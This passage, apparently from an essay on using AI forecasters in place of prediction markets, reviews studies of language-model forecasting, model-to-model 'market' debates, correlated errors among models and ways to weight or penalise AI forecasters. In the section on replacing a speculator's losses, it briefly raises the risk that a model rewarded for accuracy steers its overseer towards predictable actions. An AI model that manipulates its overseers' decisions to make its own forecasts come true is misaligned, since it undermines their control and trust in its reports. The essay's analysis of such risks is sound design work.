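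Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, guards against leaked answers more thoroughly. She gave models the registered plans of studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' reported cut-off dates, and she didn't let them search the web. The full sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, could fairly answer only the 862 questions from papers released since May. Its mean squared error, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcome, was well below that of two simple alternatives:

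| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the studies she kept, but they recognised results from some studies she had excluded because of earlier publicity. Each model still beat the average effect after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those it had forecast best.

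This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can forecast effects. Almost all of the studies assigned their treatments at random, so their results measure what the treatments caused, without decision selection bias. However, the AI forecasts were compared with simple averages, not with human experts. Vivalt could match only about a tenth of her initial 14,103 questions to suitable results, and these may have been easier than the rest. Koyun's method of hiding the treatment would help test whether some of the accuracy comes from knowing how large effects on a given outcome usually are.

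An earlier test, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), did include human forecasters. GPT-4 simulated participants' answers in 70 American survey experiments. Its forecasts of the effects were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and remained accurate for studies unpublished when its training data ended. However, it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. That might not change the ranking of two policies, but it matters for a rule with a fixed margin. If a forecaster doubled every effect, a bill that would add 1.2 points would appear to add 2.4 and would clear a margin of 2.

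Some subjects are also harder for AI to forecast than others. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 economics experiments, but worse results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, all of which legislatures deal with.

Futarchy depends on conditional forecasts, and AI systems seem to do worse on these than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago FRI found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at FRI expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

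An AI system can at least work through far more cases than a person can. Ten yes-or-no facts about the economy produce 1,024 combinations, and a model could compare a policy with the status quo in each. If those facts included everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, the comparison would show the policy's effect. The comparison would still go wrong if the model lacked an important fact, such as the alarm that prompted overseers to order a shutdown in the earlier example.

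FRI plans to test such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which nobody can do with a law. Accurate forecasts in the game would not prove that a model could forecast the effects of real policies, but poor ones would be a clear warning against relying on it.

### Gathering what many people know

AI forecasters are very good at collecting published information. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. But if an engineer notices faulty backups and never writes it down, an AI forecaster can't find out by reading. A market gives her a reason to reveal it by trading.

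Researchers have tried to get some of a market's benefits by having language models trade with each other. In Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues' *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), one copy of a model acts as a market maker and another copy acts as a trader:

1. The market maker judges a claim, gives its reasons and states a probability.
2. The trader writes an argument designed to move that probability as far as possible.
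3. The market maker reads the trader's arguments so far and gives a new judgment.
4. They repeat this until the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other, or the market maker has given ten judgments.

Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two sets of moral questions (ETHICS). The table gives the average change in accuracy from the market maker's first answer to its last, in percentage points:

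| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The gains are also hard to credit to the market, because they are measured against the model's first answer, which is a weak baseline. A model that reconsidered its answer several times without a market might improve as much. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate between models, although debate produced larger gains over its own starting point in some set-ups.

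The procedure leaves out most of what makes a market useful. The trader has no private information and no money, and it is instructed to move the price whether or not the price is wrong. The tests also don't involve forecasting, because the questions have known answers. They show that criticism from a second copy of a model can help the model use what it already knows, especially if it is mid-sized.

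A stable price in such a market can be misleading. Suppose the price starts at a 50 percent chance that a computer system has a hidden flaw, and three employees each find an independent clue that is twice as likely if the flaw exists than if it doesn't. The first trades the price up to 67 percent, the second to 80 and the third to 89. Now suppose three copies of a model read the same report, which contains one such clue. The first moves the price to 67 percent, and the others agree and leave it there. In both cases trading stops because everyone agrees, but the models' price reflects only one clue instead of three.

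The value of adding models depends on how closely their errors are related. If each model's typical error is s and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the typical error of an average of n models is s × √(r + (1 − r)/n). With an error of 10 points for each model, averaging gives:

| Models averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
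| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is worth only two independent ones.

Running the same model again adds very little. When Vivalt repeated her requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by about 0.01 standard deviations on average but missed the results by about 0.1, so nearly all of the error was common to both runs.

It is harder to judge whether different models share errors. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, so those sets must also closely resemble one another. This suggests that many entries add little to the price or to one another, although it measures the similarity of the forecasts, not of their errors. In the Metaculus tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored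 about −2. Larger teams did worse, which Metaculus attributes to the weaker bots that joined. The result therefore doesn't prove that the bots shared errors, but it does show that adding more AI forecasters doesn't always improve a team's score.

Almost everyone may be underestimating AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have done so every year. If an overseer asked several models how soon a new system might become dangerous, the models could all give the same falsely reassuring answer.

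### What would replace a speculator's losses?

A speculator who forecasts badly loses money and so has less influence on later prices, without anyone having to judge her competence. An overseer can copy this by giving each model a weight and multiplying it by the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose two models start with equal weights. One gives a data loss an 80 percent chance, the other gives it 40 percent, and the loss occurs. Their shares of the total weight become two thirds and one third. Two bettors who started with equal money and divided it between the possible outcomes in proportion to these probabilities would end up with the same shares of their combined money.

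This works only if the models disagree. If both had given the loss a 1 percent chance, their relative weights would stay the same, and the overseer would need an outside forecaster to take over.

Rewarding past accuracy could also favour a model that steers the overseer towards predictable actions. She should therefore calculate each model's weight from events that the forecasts can't influence, or from actions chosen at random, with the scores adjusted to suit. Questions about the past are easier to use, and developers can rerun them repeatedly, but a model trained on the answers will look more accurate than it is. When several models have the same information, zero-sum scoring could remove their incentive to steer the overseer.

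Losses also discourage uninformed people from betting in a market, whereas a language model will usually answer whatever an overseer asks. The model's stated uncertainty could help the overseer screen out uninformed forecasts. Vivalt asked six models for ranges that should contain 80 percent of the results, and the ranges from five of them contained between 75 and 83 percent. Forecasts with wider ranges also had larger errors. An overseer could refuse to act automatically on a forecast with a wide range and ask people to investigate.

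A fine won't affect a model's forecasts unless the model has been trained to respond to fines, so financial losses should fall on the developer, which can improve or withdraw the model. A contract could require the developer to pay a deposit and lose part of it for poor forecasts. The overseer would also need a second supplier, because it couldn't credibly threaten to replace the only available forecaster.

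None of this gives the engineer a reason to report the faulty backups, but a company could pay her for improving the model's forecast. Suppose her report raises the model's estimate of Plan A's risk from 2 to 10 percent. Under a logarithmic score worth $1,000 a point, she would receive about $1,609 if a data loss followed and pay $85 if it didn't. If the risk really is 10 percent, she expects to gain $84. If it is still 2 percent, she expects to lose $51. This restores a small market in which the model sets the price and people supply information it lacks. As with other conditional bets, her payment can't be settled if the company cancels Plan A, which her report may lead it to do.

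### Keeping the market and replacing the traders

An overseer could let the owners of AI systems bet their own money, so that they lose money on bad forecasts and the overseer doesn't have to design another penalty. Some owners already place such bets. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June and had made 6 percent by September. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence about AI traders in general. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says he expects AI systems to dominate prediction exchanges soon.

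AI traders could help most with the small markets that people ignore. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In the first worked example, a trader who knew that an unpopular bill was undervalued expected to make only a fifth of a cent per asset. Each asset cost 62 cents, so if her purchases didn't affect the price, she would have to buy $3.1 million of assets to recover $10,000 in research costs, but only $1,550 to recover $5.

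A sponsor could therefore attract AI traders with a much smaller subsidy. An automated market maker with a liquidity parameter of $50 can lose at most about $35 on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50 percent. A trader who correctly moved the price to 80 percent would expect to earn almost $10, enough to pay for a few dollars of research. But manipulating the price in such a market would also cost very little, so the sponsor would rely on other AI traders to correct it.

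If the AI traders in a market all used similar models, they might not notice that the price was wrong. They would eventually lose money, and a person with better information could profit by trading against them, which would help correct the price. An overseer would lose this chance of correction if she replaced a market open to people with a panel of models.
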